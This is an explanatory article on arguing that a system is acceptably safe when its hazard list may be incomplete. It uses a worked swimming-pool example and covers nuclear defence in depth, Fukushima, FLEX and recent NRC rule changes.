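# Arguing that a system is safe when its hazard list is incomplete

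## Safety cases, hazard lists and generic defences

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, oil platforms, medical devices and weapons, usually because a regulator or a customer wants one before the system goes into service. In most of them, the engineers list the system's hazards and show how they control each one. Such a case gives no evidence about hazards that nobody listed. Some engineers therefore add, or substitute, an argument from generic defences, which are measures meant to limit harm whatever its cause, such as an alarm, a backup, an emergency stop or a return to an earlier version.

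### Hazards, hazard logs and safety cases

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. For example, a petrol leak is a hazard that can lead to an accident such as a fire. Engineers call the chain from leak to spark to fire an accident sequence. They record each hazard, and how they control it, in a hazard log. The British Ministry of Defence gives detailed rules for keeping one in ASEMS's *Hazard Log* (2022), a chapter of its online manual for managing the safety of military equipment. Staff enter each hazard, work out the accident sequences it could lead to, rate the risk, record the agreed controls and name somebody responsible for each control. They should close the entry only when they have evidence that the controls are in place. The log has to cover conceivable accidents as well as past ones, and staff should never delete an entry. If they decide that a hazard does not matter,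 they mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and write down why.

The safety case draws on the log. In ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". One stated purpose of the case is to document that "all identified risks" are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, a term from British safety law meaning that reducing the risk further would cost out of all proportion to the gain. Other industries lay their cases out differently. There is no single correct structure, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which members of a British network of safety engineers wrote for use in any sector. The group wants authors to keep the case up to date for as long as the system is in use, and to look for evidence against their claims as well as for them.

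### How a hazard-directed argument works

A hazard-directed argument is an argument that a system is safe because its makers have dealt with every identified hazard. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) lays out the structure of such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows an argument as a diagram of linked boxes. The top box contains the claim that the system is acceptably safe to operate. Below it is the strategy, which is to argue over all hazards, and below that is a claim for each hazard that the makers have mitigated it. Evidence such as a test report supports each of these claims. Two more boxes are attached to the strategy. One refers to the hazard list, and the other contains the assumption that "All hazards are completely and correctly identified".

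An invented example shows how much depends on that assumption. A public swimming pool has an automatic doser. One pump feeds a chlorine solution, which kills germs, into the pipe that returns water to the pool. Another feeds acid into the same pipe to keep the water from turning alkaline. A third, larger pump circulates the water. The company that installed the doser has a hazard log with four entries.

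| Hazard | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too much chlorine in the water | Sensor that stops the chlorine pump above a set level | Monthly test with a concentrated sample |
| Too little chlorine, so that germs survive | Low-level alarm and hand tests three times a day | Staff test records |
| Chemical spill in the plant room | Separate tanks, each in its own catch basin | Yearly inspection |
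| Electric shock | Automatic cut-out on every pump circuit | Electrician's certificate |

The company argues that the pool is safe because it has controlled all four hazards. One afternoon the circulation pump trips while the two dosing pumps keep running. Chlorine solution and acid collect in the same stretch of still pipe, react and give off chlorine gas. The sensor samples still water further along, so its reading stays normal. An attendant notices that the water is still and restarts the circulation pump, which releases the gas among the swimmers. Every row of the table is still true, and every control has worked as designed.

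The company inferred "the pool is safe" from "we have controlled these four", which is valid only if no other hazard matters. Nobody at the company judged the gas release to be impossible, but leaving it out of the risk estimate had the same effect on the conclusion. Let *R*<sub>L</sub> be the yearly probability of serious harm from listed hazards once the controls are in place, and *R*<sub>U</sub> the probability from unlisted ones. The true risk is roughly *R*<sub>L</sub> + *R*<sub>U</sub>, but the evidence in the table bears only on *R*<sub>L</sub>. Suppose the company has reduced *R*<sub>L</sub> to 1 in 10,000, while the gas release and other unlisted hazards come to 1 in 1,000. The true risk is then 11 in 10,000, eleven times the figure in the safety case. Even if the company halved *R*<sub>L</sub> at great expense, the total would drop only to 10.5 in 10,000.

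Analysts of spacecraft and reactors estimate the chance of a disaster by adding up the probabilities of all the accident scenarios in their model, and then compare the sum with a limit. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett argue that doing this without leaving a margin assumes that the risks outside the model are small compared with those inside it. They find that assumption counter-intuitive.

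Hawkins and colleagues propose that engineers write a second argument, called the confidence argument, to justify whatever the safety argument takes for granted. They use the term assurance deficit for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. (Later writers have built methods on listing specific reasons for doubt, or defeaters.) Hawkins and colleagues' worked example is an imaginary insulin pump with five listed hazards, including too much insulin, electric shock and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. They note that the omission of a hazard "might invalidate the safety claim". However, the confidence argument they develop in detail concerns the accuracy of the pump's design documents. They state what the engineers would have to show to justify the completeness of the hazard list, but do not try to show it.

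### Unknown and underappreciated risks

An unknown risk is one that nobody has thought of, while an underappreciated risk is one that people know about but rate too low. If nobody at the pool company ever realised that a stopped circulation pump could lead to a gas release, the release was an unknown risk. If an engineer entered it in the log and her colleagues closed the entry as "not considered credible", it was an underappreciated risk, and a longer list would not have helped.

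Benjamin and colleagues class the risks behind two of the best-known disasters as underappreciated rather than unknown. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its return in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. NASA's engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated how likely disaster was, partly because earlier flights had ended well and partly because they had not validated their models well enough. For example, they had not validated the model of foam damage to the wing's leading edge over the full range of flight conditions. Benjamin and colleagues think few truly unknown risks remained by the first crewed flight,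 since much of the technology was mature and NASA had tested the new parts extensively on the ground and in uncrewed flights.

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern risk analysis of a nuclear plant, had predicted one per 20,000, so the observed rate was about four times the forecast. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as the result of a known risk. At Three Mile Island the operators lacked adequate diagnostic instruments in the control room, a factor the Reactor Safety Study had left out of the relevant estimate, and at Chernobyl people made errors of a type that risk analysts did not yet model. Without those two accidents the rate would be one per 15,000, close to the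 forecast.

Three accidents are a weak basis for a ratio, and the comparison is between a forecast for American plants and a world total that includes a Soviet reactor of another design. Benjamin and colleagues also concede that some would call Fukushima underappreciated. Even with generous allowance for these problems, the comparison gives no support for treating the risks outside the model as negligible.

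The line between known and unknown hazards is rarely sharp. *Reducing unknown risk* (Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett et al., 2020), a review of the literature on accidents in the chemical industry, finds that companies often treat an unknown risk as fully unknown and assume they cannot act on it, although they nearly always know something about it. Sometimes one person knows of a hazard that is missing from the log. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes an imaginary safety meeting before a flight trial, where a junior engineer suspects that the pilot will have too many tasks at once but keeps quiet because he is not sure that this is a safety matter.

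### The generic-defence argument

A generic defence is a measure meant to limit harm whatever its cause, including causes nobody identified. The pool company could fit a chlorine gas detector and alarm in the hall, install a button that stops the plant, and train the lifeguards to clear the building in minutes. None of these measures depends on knowing why there is gas in the air. A generic-defence argument is an argument that a system is safe because its generic defences would also contain unidentified hazards.

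Such an argument fits the scheme of Hawkins and colleagues, who accept a gap in knowledge if the engineers can show either that evidence against the claim is unlikely to exist or that the safety argument depends little on the point. Engineers can't easily show that a missing hazard is unlikely to exist, because it would lie where nobody has looked, but they can try to show that it would do limited damage. Hawkins and colleagues reason this way about one small gap in the insulin pump's safety case, the possibility that a patient might alter the pump in a way its designers did not foresee. They accept the gap partly because they know of no reports of tampering, and partly because the pump runs consistency checks that would very probably reveal an alteration and set off an alarm.

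In the pool's arithmetic, defences that stopped nine in ten of the unlisted accidents would cut *R*<sub>U</sub> from 10 in 10,000 to 1, and the total from 11 to 2. Everything then hangs on the "nine in ten". Anyone who relies on a figure like that, or on a looser phrase to the same effect, has to assume five things:

1. Coverage: harm from unlisted causes passes through states on which the defences act.
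2. Independence: the unlisted cause does not disable the defences together.
3. No new harm: the defence does not itself injure people in the unforeseen situation.
4. Recoverability: detection and response finish before the harm is permanent.
5. Testability: some observation could show premises 1 to 4 to be false.

A generic defence covers an unlisted hazard only if the hazard passes through a state that the defence acts on. In a swimming pool hall, many different faults can release chlorine gas, but all of them raise its concentration in the air before anyone breathes it, so one detector can cover them all. Engineers who want generic protection look for points like this, late in the chain, that many causes share. Some hazards bypass these points. A parasite that tolerates chlorine, for example, can infect a hundred swimmers while the air is clean and every reading is normal. The designer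 can list the states that a defence acts on but can only guess whether unlisted hazards will pass through them. How good that guess is depends on how well people understand the ways the system can hurt someone.

Two defences can fail together far more often than their separate failure rates suggest if one event can disable both. Suppose that in a gas release the alarm fails 1 time in 100 and the lifeguards miss the signs 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, both happen in 1 release in 10,000. But if 1 release in 200 comes with a power cut that silences the alarm and leaves the lifeguards in the dark, both defences fail in at least 1 release in 200, or at least 50 times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Benjamin and colleagues cite, holds that such surprises are normal in complex plants, because subsystems share pipes, valves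 and feed lines or stand close together, so trouble in one can spread to another. Safety arguments can have the same weakness. Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to check whether several lines of argument in a safety case all depend on one gap in knowledge.

The red button shows why engineers cannot assume that a generic defence adds no new hazards. Suppose it cuts power to the circulation pump and the lights, but the dosing pumps were added later and run on a separate supply. If an attendant presses it because a child's hair is caught in a grating, the water stops circulating while the chemicals keep flowing, which creates the conditions for the gas release. Shutting down is the most common generic defence, but it is safe only where the system is safe when stopped. The Ministry of Defence has a related concern about projects that restrict the use of equipment while some safety questions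 are still open. Under ASEMS, managers ask whether the restrictions bring hazards of their own and whether several of them could interact badly.

Recoverability works as a defence only if the detection time *t*<sub>d</sub> plus the response time *t*<sub>r</sub> is less than *t*<sub>h</sub>, the time before lasting harm sets in. The managers of a swimming pool can measure *t*<sub>d</sub> and *t*<sub>r</sub>. If their gas detector needs thirty seconds and the lifeguards need two minutes to clear the hall, they can respond in time to a slow leak that stings the eyes for ten minutes before it does lasting damage, but not to a burst of gas beside a swimmer's face. They cannot measure *t*<sub>h</sub> for a hazard they have not listed, so the case for recoverability has to rest on some general reason to expect harm to build up slowly.

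Coverage, independence, the absence of new harm and recoverability are properties of the system, and a pool could have all of them without anybody knowing. Testability is about whether people can find out. The managers can release a little test gas, cut the power on a day when the pool is closed, press the red button and watch every pump, and time an evacuation. Any of these trials could show that a premise is false. But somebody has to choose the trials. Benjamin and colleagues point out that tests of separate subsystems tend to miss accidents that arise from complex interactions, and that tests of the whole system under real conditions, which might reveal them, usually cost too much to repeat often enough. For example, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

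Critics object that generic-defence arguments are unfalsifiable, because a hazard goes on the list once somebody names it, and hazards that nobody has named cannot be used to test the argument. They conclude that if no possible observation counts against the argument, it gives a regulator no reason to believe that the system is safe.

### Three positions

Some safety engineers mainly want to improve the hazard list, and Lindhout and colleagues lean this way. They see a significant gap between the accidents that chemical companies foresee and the major accidents that happen, and blame much of it on poor analysis. Companies let one worst case stand for a whole family of smaller and likelier accidents, look only at single failures, or learn little from accidents elsewhere. In ASEMS's *Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021), the Ministry of Defence recommends combining several techniques,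 such as checklists, reviews of past accidents and structured brainstorming, because no single one is likely to be enough. It warns that neglecting this work can create "an illusion of safety". Leong and colleagues searched the literature on more than thirty safety topics and compiled a reference list of possible causes under six headings (human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment), but cautioned against relying too heavily on any checklist. Leong's doctoral thesis, *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment* (2018), builds this into a procedure for identifying, documenting and tracking uncertainties. He tried the procedure on existing techniques and discussed it with practitioners, and claims only that it is plausible that it helps. The great advantage of listing a hazard is that engineers can often then remove it. If the pool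 company had thought of the gas, it could have fitted a cheap switch that stops the dosing pumps whenever the water stops moving. The drawback is that nobody knows how long the full list would be, so nobody can state what share of it a search has found. Lindhout and colleagues themselves conclude that identifying hazards is never finished.

Others would rely on generic defences. They argue that if new technology and unforeseen interactions keep producing hazards, money spent on more brainstorming may protect fewer people than money spent on detectors, barriers and practised emergency crews. Perrow's account of complex plants supports this argument, since listing exercises are worst at finding hazards that arise from hidden interactions. It also raises a problem, because a failure that spreads between subsystems may disable the defences too. Lindhout and colleagues ask whether resilience engineering,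 the study of how systems keep working or recover after unforeseen disturbances, could cover whatever risk remains uncontrolled, but they leave the question open. Relying on generic defences alone is hard to defend. The pool company would install a gas detector without ever asking where gas might come from, and the detector would only limit the injuries from a release that a flow switch would have prevented.

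Most practical proposals combine the two. Engineers argue each listed hazard separately, use generic defences against the rest, and support each part with separate evidence. Hawkins and colleagues include some of this in their suggested remedies for an assurance deficit. Where engineers cannot show with enough confidence that a piece of software is safe, they can add a hardware backup, restrict the conditions of use, or find an independent source of evidence. Some would also keep a margin in the risk figures. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that reports to the agency's head and to Congress, called in its 2014 annual report for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk of a new rocket and the highest risk that NASA would accept. It is hard to decide how much credit each part of a combined case deserves. An engineer who has already counted the gas detector among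 the controls for a listed hazard cannot count it again at full value against the unlisted ones, and a manager with a good detector may feel less need to pay for another search of the plant room.

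## Defence in depth in nuclear power

Defence in depth is the use of several successive layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to harm. It is probably the best-known generic defence, and reactor engineers have relied on it since the 1950s. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to military strategy, in which commanders set up several lines to delay an enemy instead of relying on one strong line. Its engineering example is a ship, which is less likely to be left adrift with four reasonably reliable engines than with one superb engine. Mixing engine types, such as diesel and nuclear steam, reduces the risk further.

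### From three lines of defence to five levels

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, published a study of the worst accidents those reactors might have. The commission said it would require "multiple lines of defense" against accidents that might release fission products, the intensely radioactive atoms left when uranium splits. If an accident destroyed the core, the steel vessel around it and the building around the vessel would still have to fail before the public was in danger. The commission admitted that these structures were not impregnable. Their designers had allowed for accidents "which can be regarded as credible", so the strength of the layers depended on a list of accidents from the start. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975, found no earlier definition of defence in depth when they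 compiled *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History*.

Clifford Beck, the older commission's deputy director of regulation, gave Congress a fuller version in April 1967. His first line of defence was high quality in design, construction and operation, so that accidents rarely start. The second was safety systems that stop a mishap from growing, such as spare shutdown devices, emergency cooling and emergency power from independent sources. The third limited the consequences, mainly through the containment building with its sprays, coolers and filters. Beck also described four physical barriers, one inside another: the ceramic fuel, the metal tubes around it (the cladding), the pressure-tested cooling system and the containment. Engineers still use "defence in depth" for both the lines and the barriers.

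The barriers are a clear example of a generic defence. The statements collected by the NRC staff include a call for barriers to the escape of radioactive material "from whatever cause", and a containment building holds back steam and fission products whether the cause was a pipe, a pump or an operator. The coverage premise is stronger here than in most industries, because nearly all the harm a reactor can do to people nearby comes from one well-understood store of material.

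Regulators kept adding to the idea of defence in depth. By 1994 an NRC document listed accident management, the choice of site and emergency plans among its elements. In 1996 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, set out five levels: preventing abnormal operation, controlling it, controlling the accidents that designers planned for, controlling severe accidents beyond those, and limiting the effects of a release. Drouin and colleagues found that NRC documents had never defined the term consistently, because each writer used it to suit the document in hand. There was more agreement about why the layers are needed, and most of the reasons that NRC staff gathered concern uncertainty or lack of knowledge.

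### Probabilistic risk assessment and its missing scenarios

From the 1970s engineers had another way to deal with uncertainty, which was to calculate it. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or the loss of power from the grid. For each one they draw a tree of what could happen next, depending on which safety systems work. They estimate how often each system fails, multiply the probabilities along every branch that ends in a damaged core, and add up the branches:

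core damage frequency = Σ (frequency of starting event *i*) × (probability of core damage, given *i*)

Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, all its emergency generators fail on 2 in 1,000 of those occasions, and the crew cannot restore power in time in 1 in 10 of those cases. This sequence has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 per year. Analysts extend the calculation to estimate the conditional containment failure probability, the chance that the containment fails once the core is damaged, and the large early release frequency, the yearly rate of releases too large and too early for people nearby to get away.

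These calculations exposed gaps in the layered rules. In one type of accident, high-pressure coolant from the reactor breaks into low-pressure pipes and bursts them outside the containment. The leak therefore bypasses the containment, which is the strongest building in the plant. Analysts found this sequence by modelling the whole plant, after regulators who had considered each layer separately had missed it.

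A PRA can still include only the sequences that analysts have identified. Some gaps are known, as in the late 1990s, when analysts modelled fire damage to cables but not smoke damage to equipment. Others are discovered only when something fails. On 18 December 1995 a transformer fault shut down a reactor at the South Texas Project that was running at full power. All 57 control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction, should have dropped fully into the core, but three stopped just short of the bottom. Staff had tested the rods after the last refuelling, but the test timed each rod only until it began to brake, and these three stuck further down. Investigators traced the problem to fuel assemblies of a new design, which became liable to buckle after some time in the reactor. The reactor stayed safely shut down because the designers had given the rods more stopping power than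 they needed.

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, use this incident to argue that no PRA can account for undiscovered failures. Engineers can calculate the chance that a protection fails only from what they know at the time. If an event reveals a way of failing that nobody had discovered, then nobody could have calculated beforehand the probability that the protection would fail in that event. Analysts who put a number on the protection have tacitly assumed that no important discoveries remain. Wortman and Kee conclude that PRA estimates are always too optimistic, and that engineers should compensate with defence in depth and safety margins.

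The conclusion is a little too strong. Leaving out scenarios lowers a risk estimate, but analysts often make cautious assumptions about the scenarios they include, which raises it, and the argument does not show which effect is larger. The argument also does not rule out a rough estimate of the missing risk from the record of past surprises, as NASA has tried to do. It does show that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) cannot establish its own completeness.

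### Structuralists and rationalists

By the late 1990s the NRC wanted to use PRA to drop rules that did little for safety. In a 1995 policy statement, it said it would use PRA more, in a way that supported the traditional philosophy of defence in depth. A 1998 guide allowed plant owners to justify changes with risk figures if the changes were consistent with that philosophy, but nobody had said how to tell whether they were.

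The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of experts that reviews the NRC's work, objected to "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" in a 1999 letter to the NRC's chairman, *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*. Its members had seen such appeals block changes that the risk figures appeared to support. For example, regulators were reluctant to set new risk-based leakage limits for the thin tubes in which reactor water heats a separate supply of water to make steam, because the tubes count as one of the barriers. Similar worries also delayed requirements for software-based control systems.

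The committee attached a paper by four of its members and staff, Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers, that traced the trouble to two ideas of what defence in depth is for. Structuralists ask, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" If the cladding fails, the cooling system should hold the radioactive material; if that fails, the containment should; and if the containment fails, there should be a plan to move people away. The answers are written into the regulations, and structuralists consider a plant that complies to have enough depth. They would require a containment and an emergency plan even for a reactor whose calculated chance of core damage was one in a billion.

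Rationalists start by setting a numerical limit on risk and using PRA to show that the plant meets it. They then ask how uncertain the result is, especially because of what the model leaves out, and add layers of defence to make up for that uncertainty. In their view, a plant needs fewer layers when the analysis is better, and the ACRS accepted that a consistent rationalist might one day license a reactor with no containment.

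The committee asked for as quantitative a justification as possible that any layer is both necessary and sufficient. Its worked example is a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Earlier NRC research had suggested that such a plant generally meets the NRC's goal for the risk of prompt death even if its containment fails in about half of all core-damage accidents. The committee expressed that goal as a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000. (Half of 1 in 10,000 is 5 in 100,000, so the figures fit only if no more than a fifth of the containment failures are large and early.)

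The committee did not think this settled whether a half-reliable containment was enough. It wanted the NRC to set a third limit, on the uncertainty in the release estimate. If the NRC required the upper end of the estimated range to stay below 3 in 100,000, and the analysts' range ran up to 8 in 100,000, the plant would lack depth and its owner would have to build a better containment or bring the estimate down. The further the average lay below its own limit, the more uncertainty the committee would tolerate.

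A limit on the calculated range of uncertainty would give regulators a reason to stop adding layers, which they had lacked. But the range reflects analysts' doubts about the scenarios in the model, and a scenario that nobody has thought of does not widen it. A new type of reactor with a short and careless list of accidents could have a narrower range than an old one whose engineers had spent decades finding hazards. The committee knew that the calculation would miss much of the uncertainty. It suggested setting the limit low enough to leave room for what was missed, and conceded that this would take considerable judgement.

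The committee recommended rules where the risk models were weak. Analysts had to guess what share of fires would be large enough, and in the right place, to destroy the cables of two redundant systems, so the committee thought the NRC should prescribe inspections and strict controls wherever a fire could do this. For smoke, it suggested barriers. Nobody could calculate how much these measures reduced the risk, so the NRC would have to declare how much was enough. The rationalist approach works tolerably well in these cases because somebody has noticed the gap in the models. A structuralist can ask what happens if a barrier fails even when nobody knows why it would.

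Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise. At the top level the NRC would keep the structuralist view, with separate goals for preventing core damage and for containing it, so that no plant could rely on prevention alone. Below that, engineers would add layers only where the PRA was uncertain or left something out. How far down to apply the structuralist view was a question of policy. They saw the compromise as a practical step and expected the rationalist view to prevail once PRA could handle most of the phenomena that matter. They also admitted that neither view provides a reliable way to tell when there is enough depth. Both depend on knowledgeable people discussing it and agreeing.

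That admission gives considerable support to critics of generic-defence arguments. If no finding could show a layer to be unnecessary, then "we need it for defence in depth" cannot be disproved, and the committee had seen people use it that way. A limit on uncertainty would at least make some of these claims testable.

### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose that a plant has three barriers and that each fails on 1 demand in 100, where a demand is an occasion on which the barrier has to work. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

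0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that all three barriers fail from a common cause, such as a flood that reaches every pump room, on 1 demand in 1,000. If *p* is the failure rate of each barrier and *q* the rate of the shared cause, the chance of losing all three is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*³. That comes to 0.001001, or about 1 in 1,000, which is about a thousand times higher than if the barriers failed independently. The three barriers together are now only ten times less likely to fail than one alone.

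| Design | Barriers fail separately | Shared cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three barriers, no shared cause | 1 in 1,000,000 | none | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three barriers, shared cause on 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with each barrier ten times more reliable | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A fourth barrier that the shared cause also defeats | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
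| A fourth barrier that the shared cause leaves alone | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

When most of the risk comes from a shared cause that can disable several barriers at once, improving those barriers or adding more of the same kind reduces the risk very little. Adding one mediocre barrier that the shared cause cannot disable reduces it a hundredfold. Engineers therefore put backup systems in separate rooms, buy them from different makers and run them on different power supplies. These measures address shared causes that somebody can imagine.

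To show with 95 per cent confidence that the barriers fail together less than once in a million demands, an operator would need about three million demands without a joint failure, which would take 250,000 years at one a month. Tests of single barriers are much quicker, but they measure only *p*, and the argument depends on *q*. In software, researchers have tested the assumption of independent failure directly in experiments.

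Regulators know that the levels of defence cannot be fully independent. The IAEA's current method for checking them, set out in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), calls for independence "to the extent reasonably practicable", especially between the level that controls planned-for accidents and the one that handles severe accidents. For each level, assessors work through the challenges a safety function might face, the mechanisms behind each challenge, and the measures that prevent those mechanisms. The agency therefore checks a generic defence by using a long list of things that could go wrong.

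Favarò and Saleh (2014) point out in *Observability-in-Depth* that a barrier that absorbs faults also hides the signs of them, so operators may notice a problem later and have less time to act. Their clearest example comes from coal mining. Miners seal off a worked-out section to protect the rest of the mine, and methane can build up unseen to an explosive level behind the seal. Twelve miners died this way at the Sago mine in West Virginia in 2006. Favarò and Saleh want operators to monitor the state of every barrier and of whatever lies behind it. Their searches of the NRC's event reports found 89 mentions of unmonitored release paths and 1,477 of lost containment, but these are keyword counts and do not show how often a barrier hid the problem.

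### Fukushima

Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, were running on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. They shut down as designed, and the emergency diesel generators started. A reactor core gives off heat for years after shutdown and needs cooling water, and most of the cooling systems needed electricity. About fifty minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high came over the sea wall and flooded the ground around Units 1 to 4, which was 10 metres above sea level.

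The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators, and 12 stopped working. If each had failed independently on 1 demand in 100, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about one in 80 billion trillion. The engineers had added some diversity by cooling three of the generators with air instead of seawater. Two of these were at ground level and escaped the flood, but water reached the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors, which made them useless. The third, at Unit 6, kept running, and its power saved Units 5 and 6, which had been shut down for maintenance but still had fuel to cool. It served as the barrier in the last row of the table.

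The flood also took out the batteries at Units 1 and 2, leaving operators with dark control rooms and few working instruments. Unit 1 had an emergency condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. Its designers had made the valves close if the circuit that detects broken pipes lost power, a sensible precaution against a leak. When the flood cut that power, the valves closed or nearly closed, and for hours many of the people in charge believed the condenser was still working. The precaution did harm in a situation its designers had not foreseen.

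The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi melted. Crews had to vent the containments by hand, in darkness and high radiation, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. Emergency planning, the outermost layer of defence, did get people away. More than 100,000 left their homes, and nobody died of acute radiation sickness. However, dozens of patients died during or soon after a badly organised evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes.

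At Fukushima, one flood disabled layers that had seemed independent, so the independence that the arithmetic assumes did not hold. The flood was on the hazard list. In 2008 engineers at Tepco, the company that ran the plant, calculated that a large offshore earthquake could send water nearly 16 metres up the site, and managers put off acting on the result while they asked for further study. Fukushima is therefore weak evidence about hazards that nobody has imagined, but much better evidence about what happens when engineers count layers without asking what the layers share. Asking the structuralists' question of one barrier at a time would not have been enough either, because somebody also had to ask what would happen if the plant lost all its power at once, for days.

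### Portable equipment for any cause

American plants already had to survive a total loss of alternating current, but only for a matter of hours. An NRC task force reported in July 2011 that the rules for accidents beyond the design basis (the set of events a plant's designers must plan for) had developed piecemeal. In March 2012 the NRC ordered the operators of every American power reactor to prepare for a loss of all alternating current together with a loss of normal access to the river, lake or sea that takes away the reactor's heat. The order, EA-12-049, defines the emergency by the state of the plant, whatever its cause, and requires each site to be able to cope with it at all its reactors at once.

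The order requires a response in three phases. The staff first keep the core and the spent fuel cool, and the containment intact, with equipment already installed in the plant. They then bring in portable pumps and generators stored on the site. Finally, supplies from elsewhere let them maintain cooling and containment indefinitely. The industry called its method FLEX, short for diverse and flexible coping strategies, and the NRC endorsed the industry's guide to it. A site with two reactors keeps three sets of the main portable equipment, so that it has a spare. Each key hose or cable has more than one place to connect. Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold more equipment and aim to deliver it within 24 hours.

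To show compliance, each owner submitted a plan to the NRC. Engineers reviewed the site's exposure to earthquakes, floods, high winds, and extreme cold and heat, and showed how the equipment would survive them. They drew up a timeline of what plant staff must do and by when, then checked it with calculations and timed walk-throughs. NRC staff reviewed the plans and sent inspectors to the sites. The timeline is the recoverability premise in practice. Suppose the batteries last eight hours, and the crew needs one hour to recognise what has happened and five more to get a portable generator running. The crew then has two hours to spare. If fallen trees block the road from the store for three hours, the generator starts an hour after the batteries run out.

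FLEX is less open than most generic defences to the objection that they can't be tested. Inspectors can time a crew, start a pump or find that a hose doesn't fit. But they can't stage the disaster, and a drill on a dry car park gives little evidence of how the crew would perform in a flood.

Critics mainly object to the plans' assumptions. Under the industry guide, planners may assume that the reactor has shut down, that nothing unrelated has broken, and that installed equipment in well-protected buildings still works, including the batteries. Units 1 and 2 at Fukushima lost their batteries within minutes. The tsunami would therefore have put a plant outside the programme's standard scenario, even though the programme was designed in response to that tsunami.

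The sharpest dispute was over how to protect the portable equipment. After Fukushima the NRC made owners recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and some results were well above the levels used in the original designs. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two for a permanent rule that requires protection only against the original levels. The majority preferred to deal with the higher figures plant by plant. Jeff Baran, who voted against the rule, objected that plants could go on preparing for hazards calculated decades earlier with much less advanced science. If a flood big enough to disable the installed generators can also disable the portable ones, then FLEX is another barrier with the same cause of failure.

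Some owners have since counted FLEX equipment in their PRAs, which lowers the calculated risk and can support requests to relax other requirements. Engineers have far less failure data for a trailer-mounted pump than for an installed one. Double counting is a danger here too, since owners may already have used the same pump to justify less maintenance elsewhere.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The order calls for numerical thresholds, where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". The 1999 argument has returned with the order, and is now mostly about new types of reactor.

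The first large change came in March 2026, when the NRC published Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for any type of reactor that Congress had asked for in 2019. The official text, eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), defines defence in depth as two or more independent and redundant layers that compensate for uncertainties, so that the plant does not rely exclusively on any single layer, "no matter how robust". A separate section, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Defense in depth*, lists the uncertainties that the measures must address, including the state of knowledge, the limits of the models, and the reliability of equipment and staff.

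The definition is structuralist, but most of the rest of Part 53 is rationalist. PRA mainly supplements the older rules, whereas under Part 53 it is central to deciding which equipment matters for safety and to planning for emergencies, as the lawyer Tison Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear*. Applicants may also use other systematic methods. The result looks much like the compromise that Sorensen and colleagues suggested. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, complains in *Part 53* that defence in depth remains "partly deterministic". It argues that a reactor with strong inherent safety may have to carry extra layers that add complexity and hardly change the risk. A structuralist would reply that the layers are there in case the risk calculation is wrong.

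In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader overhaul, under which applicants could propose their own risk-based criteria in place of existing requirements. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counts 17 measures in 553 pages and reports that the agency's chairman hopes to have a final version before the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates net savings to the agency and the industry of $1.86 billion before discounting.

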